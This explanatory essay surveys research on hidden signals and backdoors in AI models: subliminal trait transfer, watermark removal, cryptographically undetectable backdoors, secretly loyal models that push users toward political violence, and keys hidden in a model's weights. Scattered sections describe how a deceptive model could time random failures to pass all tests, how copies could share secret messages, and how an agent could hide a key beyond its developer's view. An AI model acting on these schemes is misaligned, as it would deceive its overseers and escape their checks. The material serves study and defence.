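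*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) proposes a mechanism. An instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's internal activations in a particular direction, which slightly changes which numbers the teacher produces. A student that learns to produce the same numbers acquires nearly the same shift, which also affects what it says about animals. When the experimenters removed the direction from the teacher's activations, the student acquired almost none of the preference. When they reversed the corresponding change in a trained student, more than half of the effect disappeared.

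This would explain why, as *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) puts it, the effect is most consistent when teacher and student derive from the same model. Two different models can represent cats in different ways, so the direction that changes one model's numbers may mean nothing in the other. Blank and colleagues found that a trait direction from OLMo made OLMo worse at predicting numbers from a Qwen model with the same trait.

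### Do shared weights act like a key?

A student trained on the numbers picks up the trait only if it starts from the common base model, so that model can seem like the key to the message.

Tang and colleagues tested how closely the teacher and student models have to match for a bias to transfer. They used families of small models that differ in known ways, such as their initial weights or the order of their training data. For each pairing, they counted the students that were more likely to name the target animal than any control student was. The control students had learned from an unbiased model's numbers.

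| Teacher and student | Runs in which the student beat every control | Median gain in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer is much stronger when the models are the same, but no shared property was necessary. Even when initial weights and data order both differed, gains reached 61.1 points. A cryptographic key doesn't work by degrees like this, because a key with one wrong bit reveals nothing. These results warrant some caution because the strongest transfers between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's command of language.

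In a second set of experiments, the student wrote the text and learned from the probabilities the teacher assigned to each possible next token. Here Tang and colleagues found no consistent advantage for same-model pairs, and the preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. The student receives much more information this way than from finished text, including the teacher's probabilities for animal names.

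A student model may also pick up the teacher's trait inexactly, whereas someone who decrypts a message with the right key gets exactly what the sender wrote. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes students that acquire a related trait instead of the teacher's own, and Nief and colleagues found that students of a teacher that favoured wolves often named the wolverine as their favourite.

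Secrecy is the most important difference. Outsiders without the key can't tell that a steganographic message exists, but nobody has proved the same for subliminal data. The teacher's numbers follow different probabilities from those of an unbiased model, and in some cases simple counting can pick up much of the signal. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that matched only how often the teacher used each number at the start of its lists. These lists still produced 40–92% of the original transfer in three Pythia models, but only 5–36% in four OLMo models, where counting would miss most of the signal. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* cites work that recovered the teacher's trait by searching for a prompt that would explain the data.

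Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, trained models on uniformly random numbers, without a teacher, and changed the models' favourite animal by leaving selected numbers out of the training signal. The most effective numbers varied between models, and even between training runs that followed the same recipe. This variation makes the signal hard for a human to read, but it is a poor substitute for a key when anyone can download the base model and train a copy on the suspect data. Shared weights are better understood as making a student more receptive to the signal.

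### Removing hidden messages

An overseer who can't detect a hidden message may still be able to destroy it, as wartime postal censors tried to do by deleting innocent-looking sentences at random.

The simplest method is to make the model always output its most likely token. Each prompt then has only one reply, and anyone with the weights can rerun the model to check that the operator hasn't changed that reply. This prevents the operator from adding a watermark, but a user who asks for ten different drafts gets the same one ten times. The method also doesn't remove a signal in the model's own preferences. In the experiments of Nief and colleagues, the cat preference passed to students most strongly when the teacher always chose its most likely token, although the eagle preference passed better with more random sampling.

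Outside randomness keeps the replies varied. Someone other than the operator supplies the random numbers, and the sampler must use them. In the watermarking scheme, these numbers would replace the values of u that come from the secret key. The overseer must verify that the sampler used them by rerunning at least some of the replies with the same weights. A customer with black-box access cannot do that, and the outputs alone will not reveal whether the sampler used other numbers. As with fixed sampling, a model trained to encode information in its probabilities would still do so.

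Christ and colleagues prove that a user can remove any undetectable watermark without seeing the weights, if the interface lets the user fix how a reply begins. The user requests one token, appends it to the fixed beginning, and repeats this with a new request for each token. The first token of each new reply must follow the unwatermarked model's probabilities almost exactly, because a tester could otherwise detect the watermark by asking the same question many times. For 8,000 tokens at GPT-4's 2023 prices, the attack would have raised the cost from $0.48 to $960.36, since every request must include all the text so far.

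Paraphrasing takes much less effort. A trusted person or model rewrites the reply, which destroys signals that depend on the exact wording. The rewrite may lose precision, which matters more in a contract than in a birthday poem, and it doesn't remove signals carried by the choice of facts or examples. Light editing may not be enough, because Hopper and colleagues also constructed hidden messages that survive limited interference. The paraphraser itself has to be trustworthy, since Blank and colleagues found that traits can pass through paraphrases as well as numbers.

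A filter removes only what it can detect. The number lists had already passed a filter that allowed no words. Tang and colleagues point to other studies in which preferences passed between different model families through filtered prose. Prose can carry a preference through its ordinary meaning more easily than numbers can.

### Who would read the message?

A watermark's intended reader is the developer who holds the key. If an attacker has tuned a company's language model to leak information through the company's emails, the attacker is the intended reader. If nobody has sabotaged the model, it is less clear who would read a hidden message.

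The recipient of a hidden message might be another copy of the same model, perhaps one checking the first copy's work or arguing against it in a debate whose transcript the judge reads. It might also be the same model reading its own notes later in a long task. The steganography theorem would protect such messages only if the sender and recipient shared a secret that the overseer lacked. Their shared weights are not such a secret if the overseer has them too.

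Of the possible recipients of a hidden message, a successor model has the best experimental support. Developers often train new models on the outputs of older ones, and research on subliminal learning shows that this can pass on traits that nobody deliberately put into the data. In chains of models where each learns from the one before, *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* found that a trait that reaches the first student fades only slowly. The successor does not have to decode a message or know that one exists, because training on the data changes it directly. Unlike a steganographic message, the trait can show up in ordinary answers, so a developer who thinks to ask the new model about it, for example by asking for its favourite animal, has a good chance of detecting it.

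## What access to the weights adds

A buyer who wants to see inside a kleptographic chip has to break it open. But a developer has all of its model's weights in a file, so it can copy the model, run one part at a time, or change a weight and see how the answers change.

With access to the weights, an auditor can detect the signature backdoor used to prove the black-box theorem by finding the part of the network that checks signatures. For a few simple kinds of model, however, cryptographers have proved that a trainer can plant a backdoor with no such part to find.

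### A backdoor in the random numbers

Training uses random numbers as well as data. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that for a training method called random Fourier features, a dishonest trainer only has to tamper with the random numbers. The method passes each input through a large set of waves, whose directions the trainer draws at random and then leaves fixed. Training sets only the weights of a vote over the waves, fitting them to the data.

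The dishonest trainer runs this algorithm correctly on the right data but draws the directions from a different source. Plotted as points in space, an honest trainer's directions form a round cloud. The dishonest trainer's cloud also looks round from almost every side, but along one secret line the points fall into thin, evenly spaced layers. Anyone who knows the line can move a loan application slightly along it, which shifts all the waves together and reverses the decision.

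An auditor who knew the secret would see the layers at once. Without it, telling the layered cloud from a round one is a problem called continuous learning with errors, and a feasible method for solving it would also solve hard problems about lattices. A lattice is a regular grid of points reached by adding and subtracting whole multiples of fixed arrows. Finding the shortest step between two grid points is easy in two dimensions, but nobody knows a feasible way to do it in many hundreds of dimensions.

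The trained part of the classifier does not reveal the backdoor either. If an auditor had a feasible test for recognising backdoored classifiers from their weights, anyone with a cloud of unknown origin could train a classifier on it with the honest algorithm, apply the test, and learn which kind of cloud it was. That would solve the lattice problem. The argument covers every feasible test, and it holds even if the trainer hands over the training data and the random numbers.

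Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for random networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, a standard building block. The proof relies on the difficulty of finding a planted clique. A planted clique is like a hidden group of people who all know one another, in a large crowd where a coin toss has decided whether each other pair do. Finding the group appears to be infeasible unless it is fairly large.

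These results also limit what an auditor can certify. Suppose a training method produced classifiers with no adversarial examples. If the method had an undetectable backdoor, a dishonest trainer could produce a classifier in which every input had an adversarial example, and no auditor could feasibly tell it from a robust one.

People without the key to the random Fourier features backdoor can feasibly find adversarial examples even stronger than those the key provides. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) credit Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with noticing this in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*. The backdoor, though hidden, therefore doesn't give its owner the exclusivity that Yung requires of a SETUP.

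### A backdoor that unlimited computing cannot detect

Bogdanov and colleagues construct a backdoor that is much more valuable to its owner, in a class of networks that can have many layers. The networks have to meet three conditions:

- The first layer multiplies the input by a matrix of random numbers from a bell curve. This compresses n input values into a much smaller number, m, and training never changes the matrix.
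- The later layers roughly preserve distances, so they neither pull close points far apart nor squash distant points together. Training can otherwise adjust them freely.
- The inputs are whole numbers in a limited range, such as the brightness values of pixels.

Unlike the bank's backdoor, which changed the verdict through a slight change to the application, this one lets its owner change the input while keeping the output almost the same. The key is a list z of n values, each either +1 or −1. Adding z to any input gives a second input with nearly the same output, and Bogdanov and colleagues call such a pair colliding. If a company used the network to check whether two images match, the key's owner could alter an image and still have it pass as the original.

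A small example shows why such a list is hard to find. If you draw 100 random numbers from a standard bell curve, put a plus or minus sign in front of each, and add them up, the total will typically be about 10 away from zero. Suppose you have ten such lists of numbers and want one choice of signs that brings all ten totals within 0.02 of zero. Of the 2^100 (about 1.3 × 10^30) possible choices, on average about 135 work. A searcher trying a billion random choices a second would need about 300 billion years to find one.

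Each list of numbers stands for a row of the first layer, and a choice of signs that works is a possible z. The dishonest trainer avoids the search by choosing z first and then drawing rows whose numbers nearly cancel under its signs. RSA similarly depends on multiplying being easier than factoring.

Some methods do better than trial and error, but they fall far short of finding the best lists that exist. Suppose the network compresses a million pixel values into 1,000 numbers. With a typical list of signs, each total has a size of about 1,000. Ignoring constants, the best known feasible algorithm finds a list that makes the totals about 30 times smaller, but lists exist that make them about 2^1000 times smaller.

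Bogdanov and colleagues define a backdoor's strength as a ratio. The numerator is the smallest output difference that a feasible search can achieve without the key, and the denominator is the largest difference that the owner ever gets with it. A strength above 1 means the key gives the owner an advantage. They prove that the strength is at least of the order of 2^(n/m) / (β√(nm)), where β measures how much the later layers distort distances. The advantage therefore grows exponentially with the compression ratio n/m.

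### Statistical and computational undetectability

A tester with unlimited time could find the backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues, because they are only computationally undetectable. The backdoor of Bogdanov and colleagues is statistically undetectable, so even a tester with unlimited time and a full copy of the weights would learn very little about whether it is present.

The total variation distance between honest and backdoored models equals the largest advantage any test can have in the referee's guessing game, however long the test runs. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that this distance is at most on the order of √(m/n), up to a logarithmic factor.

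The proof depends on counting how many lists z work for each matrix. The dishonest procedure produces each matrix with its honest probability multiplied by that number, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. If every matrix had the same number of working lists, honest and dishonest matrices would follow exactly the same distribution. The numbers vary, but only slightly when n is much larger than m, so in that case the two distributions are close.

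Statistical undetectability is stronger than the computational kind because it holds against testers with unlimited time, but weaker because √(m/n) shrinks too slowly as the network grows to be negligible in the cryptographers' sense. Bogdanov and colleagues give a quick test with an advantage of this order, in which the auditor squares every number in the first layer's matrix and adds up the squares. The total tends to be slightly low in a backdoored model, because the matrix has almost no effect in the direction of z.

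For the million-pixel network, the total is about a billion. Chance typically moves it by about 45,000, and the backdoor lowers it by only about 1,000. A tester who guessed "backdoored" whenever the total was low would be right about 50.4% of the time. With more than 20,000 models from the same trainer, the tester could be right 95% of the time, but a client usually receives only one model.

A tester with unlimited time could find z by searching, but would find similar lists in honest models too. The counting argument applies to any random matrix, so honestly trained networks of this class also contain colliding inputs, though nobody can feasibly find them. A colliding pair therefore doesn't prove tampering, and no auditor can truthfully certify that a network in this class has none. In an honest network these pairs do little harm, because inputs that nobody can produce on demand practically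 never turn up in use.

The owner's advantage still depends on a computational assumption. If lattice problems were easy, the backdoor would remain undetectable, but anyone could find colliding inputs in models with or without the backdoor.

### How far these models are from language models

Bogdanov and colleagues tested their approach on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small greyscale pictures of clothing. Their network turned each picture into an embedding, a list of numbers representing its content. A simple classifier that used these embeddings was about 89% accurate, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models. When they used z to alter a picture of a boot, the altered picture's embedding was much closer to the original's than another boot's was.

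They chose embeddings because the conditions they set exclude ordinary classifiers. A network that sorts pictures into ten types must output ten numbers, so it probably has to compress again in a later layer, which would move distant points close together.

The experiment doesn't establish undetectability at this size. The first layer compressed 784 pixel values into 256 numbers, which makes √(m/n) about 0.57, far too large for a useful guarantee. Bogdanov and colleagues leave the exact distance for future work. In separate trials on a single layer with 100 inputs, the planted list beat the best results of three search algorithms by a factor of hundreds of millions. But that list cancelled the matrix far more exactly than any list would in a matrix of that size without a planted list, so a tester with unlimited time could detect it. It isn't known whether a feasible test could.

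Today's language models differ greatly from the networks in these results. They have many layers, whereas the white-box results of 2022 cover networks with one hidden layer. Their first layer is a table that holds a list of numbers for each token. Training adjusts this table along with the other weights, so it isn't a frozen random matrix. Ordinary training also doesn't force the later layers to preserve distances.

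Another approach uses obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that reading it reveals little more than running it would. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* extends white-box undetectability to some language models this way. But Bogdanov and colleagues point out that models without backdoors must then contain obfuscated circuits too, and that the method is far from practical.

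These results rule out a general argument that anyone who can read a model's weights can find whatever its trainer has hidden in them, though none of the results covers a language model trained in the ordinary way. An auditor who wants assurance that reading a language model's weights would reveal anything hidden there therefore needs evidence about language models.

### Taking the random numbers away from the trainer

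Both the Fourier features backdoor and the one in deep networks depend on the trainer choosing the random numbers. Having somebody else choose them helps, but inspecting them afterwards doesn't. Cryptographers similarly derive a standard's constants from something nobody could have rigged, such as the digits of π.

Goldwasser and colleagues list three ways to arrange this. The client can supply the random numbers, the trainer can prove that it sampled them correctly, or a group of servers can generate them jointly. In the third option, each server commits to a number before seeing the others' numbers, and then they all reveal their numbers and add them up. The total is random as long as at least one server is honest.

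For the simple models in these theorems, the first option is also easy to check. Training never changes the random matrix, so the client can draw it, give it to the trainer, and confirm that the finished model still contains it. The network will still have colliding inputs, but nobody will have a key to them.

A language model doesn't allow such a simple check. Its training uses randomness in the initial weights and the order of the data, among other things, and changes nearly every weight by the end. The client would need a proof that the trainer carried out the whole calculation correctly, starting from the agreed random numbers. Such a proof would take extra computation and require an agreed algorithm. Even with better technology, it would show only that the trainer followed the algorithm on the given data, not that the data were clean or that the algorithm produces a well-behaved model.

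A developer that trains its own models controls the random numbers, so these backdoors threaten it mainly through a dishonest employee or a compromised computer. A customer who downloads a finished model has no control over those numbers.

### Disturbing the finished model

The client might instead try to disrupt a backdoor after delivery, for instance by training the model a little further. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that signature backdoors can survive this, but leave open whether their white-box backdoors can.

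The backdoor in deep networks looks easier to damage, because it depends on a very precise cancellation. If the client of the million-pixel network added random noise of about 3% to every number in the first layer, the effect of z on the totals would rise to about 3% of the effect of a typical list. By the estimate above, the best known algorithm can achieve roughly that without a key, so the owner would lose nearly all of the advantage. The noise would also disturb the later layers, which might need retraining. Adding noise works only against a backdoor of this form, in a layer that the client knows to treat.

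Smoothing averages the model's outputs over noisy copies of each input, without changing the model itself. The noise has to be larger than the attacker's changes to the input, and Goldwasser and colleagues warn that an attacker might design a backdoor that needs so much noise to neutralise that the classifier becomes useless even on unaltered inputs.

Smoothing doesn't help against colliding inputs, because the same list z works for every input, including noisy ones. If the client adds the same noise to an image and to its altered copy, the two outputs are still nearly the same, and so are their averages.

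### The hardness assumptions after 2026

All of these theorems except the statistical one depend on the underlying problems being hard to solve. In July 2026, Bogdanov and colleagues wrote that neural networks had not compromised any standardised cryptographic building block and were not expected to, but that expectation now looks wrong.

The same month, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported better attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a shortened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies haven't published their methods or named the affected systems. They say the weaknesses don't affect NIST's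 newer post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers and use different mathematics.

AI also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about the difficulty of a puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle is to find true-or-false values that satisfy a long list of short conditions. Under this hypothesis, the time needed in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of values. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) cites AI-found refutations from OpenAI and from Anthropic's model Claude, as well as an algorithm, built on the refutation, that solves the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem in less than exponential time. Guan and colleagues take this as a reason to design oversight methods that don't depend on cryptography.

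The elliptic-curve result matters for kleptography itself because the later SETUPs use elliptic curves to keep the maker's ciphertexts short. Short keys are safe only while attacks take exponential time. However, a subexponential attack can still be far too slow to carry out. Subexponential factoring algorithms have existed for decades, and RSA has remained usable with longer keys.

The refutation also has consequences for lattices. Smart (2026), in *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors*, uses it to attack learning with errors, the lattice problem behind much post-quantum cryptography. ChatGPT wrote most of the derivation. The saving is slight. Ignoring constants, the attack divides the exponent by the square root of a logarithm, which is about 4.5 for a problem of size one million. The method would start to help only at astronomically large sizes. The main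 theorem on deep networks assumes only that no polynomial-time algorithm exists, and an attack of this kind is still much slower than polynomial time.

Anthropic's lattice papers of 30 November caused more alarm. They contain a quantum algorithm for structured lattices, whose extra regularity makes encryption more efficient. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, concluded that two of the main structured-lattice problems can no longer be considered hard for quantum computers. According to an update that Tsai (2026) reproduces in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, however, the computation required also rises exponentially with the lattice's rank, the number of structured blocks it has. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, stresses that the algorithm does not break lattice-based cryptography.

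CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement from a group of outside cryptographers, estimates that attacking even the smallest versions of the NIST standards would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. The assessment's discussion of unstructured lattices matters more for the backdoor theorems, which rest on them. Anthropic found no better quantum or classical attack on these lattices, and CIRG adds that some of Anthropic's other results strengthen the case for relying on them.

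AI might still break many more of these problems. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who raises the possibility that we live in "Minicrypt", a hypothetical world where one-way functions exist but public-key encryption doesn't. In that world a SETUP would be impossible, because the device needs its maker's public key, and the lattice-based backdoors would lose their basis too. The black-box theorem would still hold, since signatures need only one-way functions. An overseer with the weights would therefore have less to fear, but one who sees only the model's answers would be no better off.

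| Result | What it assumes | Effect of the 2026 results |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box backdoors and steganography | One-way functions exist | None on the theorems, though some systems may need longer keys |
| White-box backdoor in random Fourier features | Unstructured lattice problems are hard | Slightly faster attacks in theory, none of them feasible |
| White-box backdoor in one-layer ReLU networks | Sparse PCA, a statistical problem related to planted clique, is hard | None known |
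| Deep networks: no test can reliably detect the backdoor | Nothing about computational difficulty | None |
| Deep networks: only the key's owner can produce colliding inputs | Unstructured lattice problems are hard | Slightly faster attacks in theory, none of them feasible |
| Backdoors in obfuscated networks | Secure obfuscation exists, which itself takes several assumptions | Depends on the type of obfuscation |

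## Who could hold the key to a trained model

In the backdoor theorems, a dishonest trainer keeps a secret key. A developer that trusts its staff and its data may have no such trainer to worry about, but its model could still fail in ways that tests miss. How closely such a failure resembles kleptography depends on who can produce the trigger, which might be a saboteur, nobody, the model itself, or anyone who learns a certain fact about the world. Yung's three goals for a SETUP (indistinguishability, exclusivity and forward secrecy) help compare these cases.

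### A saboteur holds the key

*AI Integrity* (2026) lists four kinds of saboteur: nation states, insiders, terrorists and misaligned AI systems. An insider can reach the training infrastructure directly, while a terrorist group with little money or expertise would probably have to plant material in public datasets. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) adds that several of these saboteurs might work together.

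A trainer with full control can use the signature backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues. This backdoor fits kleptography very closely because even an auditor who examines the network's internals can't make an input that triggers it.

An insider at a large company could use the same method but would have to get it past colleagues. Banerjee, in *Secretly Loyal AIs*, considers it fairly easy to tamper with a private copy of a model and much harder to get that copy adopted as the company's main model. Banerjee recommends an audit trail that nobody can alter and sign-off from several independent teams. An attacker needs a secret key to build the Alignment Research Center's theoretical backdoor, and a defender who obtained that key could easily tell the backdoored model from the clean one. Training records may therefore reveal a backdoor that the model's weights don't.

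Someone who can only poison the data is in a weaker position. Kaneko's result rules out a cryptographic trigger for an attacker who controls only the training labels, so they have to rely on testers not thinking of the right question.

### Secret loyalties

Much of the 2026 work on sabotage concerns secret loyalties. According to *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a model has one if someone intentionally made it advance a particular actor's interests, without operators, auditors or users being told. That actor, called the principal, might be a government, a company or an executive.

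Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built the first test models of this kind from three sizes of the open model Qwen-2.5. If a user held extreme views that would benefit one particular politician, the models encouraged the user towards extreme acts, such as political violence. Otherwise they behaved like ordinary assistants. They showed this loyalty in about 70% of new conversations that met the condition, and in at most 1% of conversations about a different politician.

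Lamerton and Roger then tried five black-box methods of exposing the loyalty, including asking the model directly and writing the start of its answer for it. They collected 30 answers for each method.

| What the auditors knew | Answers to direct questions that exposed the loyalty |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| The same, and what activates this one | 0% |
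| The same as in the second row, and the politician's name | 10–17% |

The other four methods also found nothing until the auditors knew the name. Without the name, Petri, an automated auditing agent, couldn't reliably tell the loyal models from the originals either.

In these results, the politician's name resembles a key, but it is far easier to guess than a cryptographic one. If each answer has a 10% chance of exposing the loyalty, 30 answers to questions about the right politician have a 96% chance of exposing it at least once. An auditor with a list of 1,000 politicians would need 30,000 answers to check them all, which is feasible, unlike guessing a 128-bit string. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* argues more generally that having a specific principal gives defenders a foothold. The estimate may be optimistic, though, because when Lamerton and Roger diluted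 the poisoned training data with ordinary conversations, direct questions that named the politician exposed the loyalty in only 3% of answers or none.

Reading the training data worked better than questioning the model. Lamerton and Roger had another language model rate random samples of the data for signs of trouble, and it found poisoned conversations even when they made up about 3% of the total, although with more false alarms. A developer can do this, but a customer usually can't. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* warns that inspecting content isn't enough, because traits can also pass through data that looks innocuous, as in subliminal learning.

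The agenda also explains how a loyalty can differ from a fixed trigger. An ordinary backdoor links a particular input to a particular output, both chosen in advance by the attacker. At the other extreme, a broad loyalty gives the model only an aim, so the model would have to work out in each conversation whether and how it could help the principal. Lamerton and Roger's models are close to the narrow end, and it is an open question whether anyone can build the broad kind with current methods.

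A broad loyalty has no trigger string to guess or steal, and the principal doesn't need a key or any contact with the model. It also has no cryptographic protection. A model that acts on ordinary situations will also act on a good imitation of one, so the forgery argument behind the black-box theorem doesn't apply. Recognising the behaviour is harder than triggering it. If a purchasing assistant slightly favours one supplier whenever two bids are close, each decision may look reasonable.

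An auditor can address this by swapping the names on the bids and checking whether the same name still wins. Lamerton and Roger did something similar with their 7-billion-parameter model. When they told the auditors everything about the loyalty, 18% of answers showed loyalty to the real principal, compared with 4–8% for each of four other politicians.

A model can also have a key without being loyal to anyone. Banerjee's definition of secret loyalty excludes a model that obeys any request once someone enters a password, although such a model is more like a kleptographic device than most secretly loyal models are.

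Suspicious behaviour can also arise without a saboteur. In July 2025, people found that xAI's model Grok 4 consulted Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. According to *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, xAI called this unintended and said it had emerged from the model's knowledge of its origins. Someone who sees only the answers would have trouble telling such an accident from a planted loyalty.

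Overseers who use a second model as a monitor also need to know who trained it. The agenda cites an experiment in which 32 poisoned examples were enough to put a backdoor in a safety classifier, with a loss of robustness too small for testing to detect. It recommends obtaining evaluation tools independently of the systems they evaluate, much as a buyer of a suspect chip wouldn't accept a watchdog from the same factory.

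### Nobody holds the key

Suppose a saboteur plants a signature backdoor and then loses the signing key. The backdoor remains as hard to detect as before, but it can't do any harm because nobody can produce a valid signature. The colliding inputs in honestly trained networks are harmless for the same reason.

If nobody can trigger a hidden failure at will, it is dangerous only if people can find it by chance or by searching, and testers can find it in the same ways. Jones and colleagues, in their work on forecasting, give the example of a user who tries many ways of asking a model how to make chlorine gas. That user is searching for a failure, and the developer can run a similar search before release. Users outnumber testers, but forecasting offsets some of that advantage.

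None of Yung's goals carries over here in a useful form. No theorem guarantees that testers can't detect the failure, and a phrasing that gets past a model's safeguards works for anyone who hears of it.

Failures by pure chance can still escape a short test. Hubinger, in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, estimates the risk for a model that has passed every test so far. The calculation treats all failure rates as equally likely beforehand and assumes that the tests resemble real use. After n clean tests, the chance of at least one failure in the next m uses is then

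m / (n + m + 1).

After a million clean tests, the risk of at least one failure in 10,000 uses is about 1%. After only 10,000 clean tests, at least one failure in a billion uses is almost certain. Overseers who can tolerate a few isolated failures need far fewer tests than those who can't tolerate any.

Hubinger also considers a deceptive model that deliberately fails at random, at the rate that gives it the best chance of passing every test and then failing at least once in use. For 10,000 tests and a billion uses, that rate is about one in 87 million, and the plan would succeed more than 99.9% of the time. Such a model doesn't need a key, but it would fail only about a dozen times and couldn't choose when. Nobody else could either, whereas the owner of a planted backdoor can choose the loan application or the day on which the model fails.

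### The model holds the key in its weights

A model might be able to keep a secret of its own, for instance to recognise messages from other copies of itself, but whether this would work depends on the kind of secret.

A symmetric secret is a single key used both to hide messages and to read them, like the key the two prisoners share. An asymmetric secret has a private half and a public half, as in a signature scheme.

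If copies of a model share a symmetric key and have only their weights in common, the key must be in the weights. Anyone who has the weights, including the developer, can in principle run any computation the model can. The developer may not need to find the key, because it can give a suspicious message to another copy and observe what that copy does with it.

An asymmetric key pair doesn't solve this problem. For one copy of the model to sign a message to another, the weights must also contain the private key, and the developer can then run the signing procedure. If the weights contain only the public key, neither the developer nor any copy of the model can sign, so the mechanism needs an outside signer. Young and Yung's RSA device protects its secrets from reverse engineers only because it never contained the maker's private key.

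A model that works as an agent might store a key somewhere else. It could generate a new key pair during a long task and save the private key in its notes, but a developer that records the notes will have the private key too. If the agent managed to put the key on a server that the developer can't see, the key would stay secret from the developer. The agent would then be in the position of an outside saboteur, which may be why *AI Integrity* includes misaligned AI systems in its list of threats.

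Even if the developer can find such a message in principle, doing so is difficult in practice. The developer has to suspect that the message exists and reproduce the conditions under which a copy of the model would respond to it. The Alignment Research Center points out that most trained networks remain largely obfuscated to the people who try to understand them. A secret in the weights may go unnoticed for a long time, but only because nobody has worked out how to read it yet.

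A customer who sees only answers has no such option. A pseudorandom function hides its key from black-box testers whether the key is in the weights or held by a saboteur, so indistinguishability can survive. Putting the key in the weights removes exclusivity, because everyone who has the weights has the key, and anyone can get the weights of a publicly downloadable model. It also removes forward secrecy, because a developer that learned in June how to decode the copies' messages could read the transcripts from January.

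### The world supplies the key

A trigger can also be a fact that testers can't fake but a model can check. The standard example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that RSA Laboratories published as a factoring challenge. It is the product of two large primes, and nobody has publicly factored it. A model could behave well until its input contains those two primes and badly from then on. Hubinger credits this example to Paul Christiano, another AI alignment researcher.

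The model can check the condition with a single multiplication, but a tester would have to find the number's prime factors to trigger it. Even a perfect understanding of the model wouldn't help the tester find them. Adversarial training, a standard remedy that trains a model on inputs that make it misbehave, is impossible when nobody can supply the input. Yet the model could well encounter the factors eventually, because someone will probably publish them.

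Hubinger generalises this to any condition that is easier to check than to produce. In a simpler case, a model trained on web text could behave differently after some date later than its training data. A tester can type a future date into a prompt, but inventing a year's news that is consistent in every detail would be much harder.

Some trigger conditions may be impossible to meet. If a model misbehaves when it receives the factors of RSA-2048, a tester can prove that a triggering input exists, because mathematicians know that the number isn't prime. But a model could instead misbehave only when it receives a text whose SHA-512 hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, is all zeros. Experts expect that such texts exist, but nobody has proved it, so the tester can't prove that any input would trigger the misbehavior.

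Christiano proposes that the tester describe an input without producing it, such as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048", and then estimate how the model would behave on such an input. Hubinger notes that this is difficult because nobody can run the model on examples of such inputs, and that it depends on good tools for seeing what happens inside the model. Someone who had the weights and had located the check could also force its result to "yes" and see what the model did next. A customer with black-box access couldn't use either method.

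### The factoring records of 2026

People have found the keys to several smaller RSA challenge numbers by factoring them. The record had stood at 829 bits since 2020. *New RSA number factored* (Cook, 2026) reports that Eric Lu announced the factors of the 862-bit RSA-260 on 3 September 2026. Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis factored the 896-bit RSA-896 with the help of Anthropic's model Claude.

*RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the two factors, each 135 digits long. Finding them took ten days and about 30 GPU-years of computing, according to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026). A computer can check them in a fraction of a second.

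A model triggered by the factors of RSA-896 would have passed every possible test until that September. Now anyone can check for the trigger by pasting the factors into a prompt. This kind of trigger stops being secret as soon as somebody publishes the answer, so developers can add each newly solved puzzle to their tests. They would have to do so quickly, because the answer could reach a model already in use on the same day.

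RSA-2048 is about 35 billion times as hard to factor as RSA-896, by the usual formula for the best known factoring method, ignoring its smaller terms. Factoring it at the efficiency of Weis's run would take about a trillion GPU-years. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, considers the number still out of reach for ordinary computers. In November, AI agents at Google DeepMind found cheaper attacks on 1,024-bit RSA keys, but Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reports that 2,048-bit keys remain secure.

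A better algorithm could make these estimates irrelevant, and its discoverers might not publish it. Anthropic and OpenAI found the weaknesses they have not disclosed "in recent months" and consulted the US government about what to reveal and when. These findings didn't break RSA-2048, according to a Financial Times report relayed in bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026). But if somebody factored RSA-2048 and kept quiet, they alone could trigger Christiano's imaginary model. They would have the same exclusive power as a kleptographer without having touched the model. Once the factors were public, anyone could trigger it.

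### Honest and dishonest developers

| Who can produce the trigger | Can black-box tests find it? | Can only one party use it? | Can someone with the weights use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A saboteur with full control of training | No | Yes | No |
| A saboteur who can only poison data | Yes, if testers think of the right situation | No | Yes, once they know the situation |
| Nobody, but people can stumble on it | Yes, with enough tests | No | Yes, once they find it |
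| The model, from a secret in its weights | No | No | Yes, in principle |
| Anyone who learns a certain fact | Only once testers know the fact | Only while one party keeps the fact secret | Only once they know the fact |

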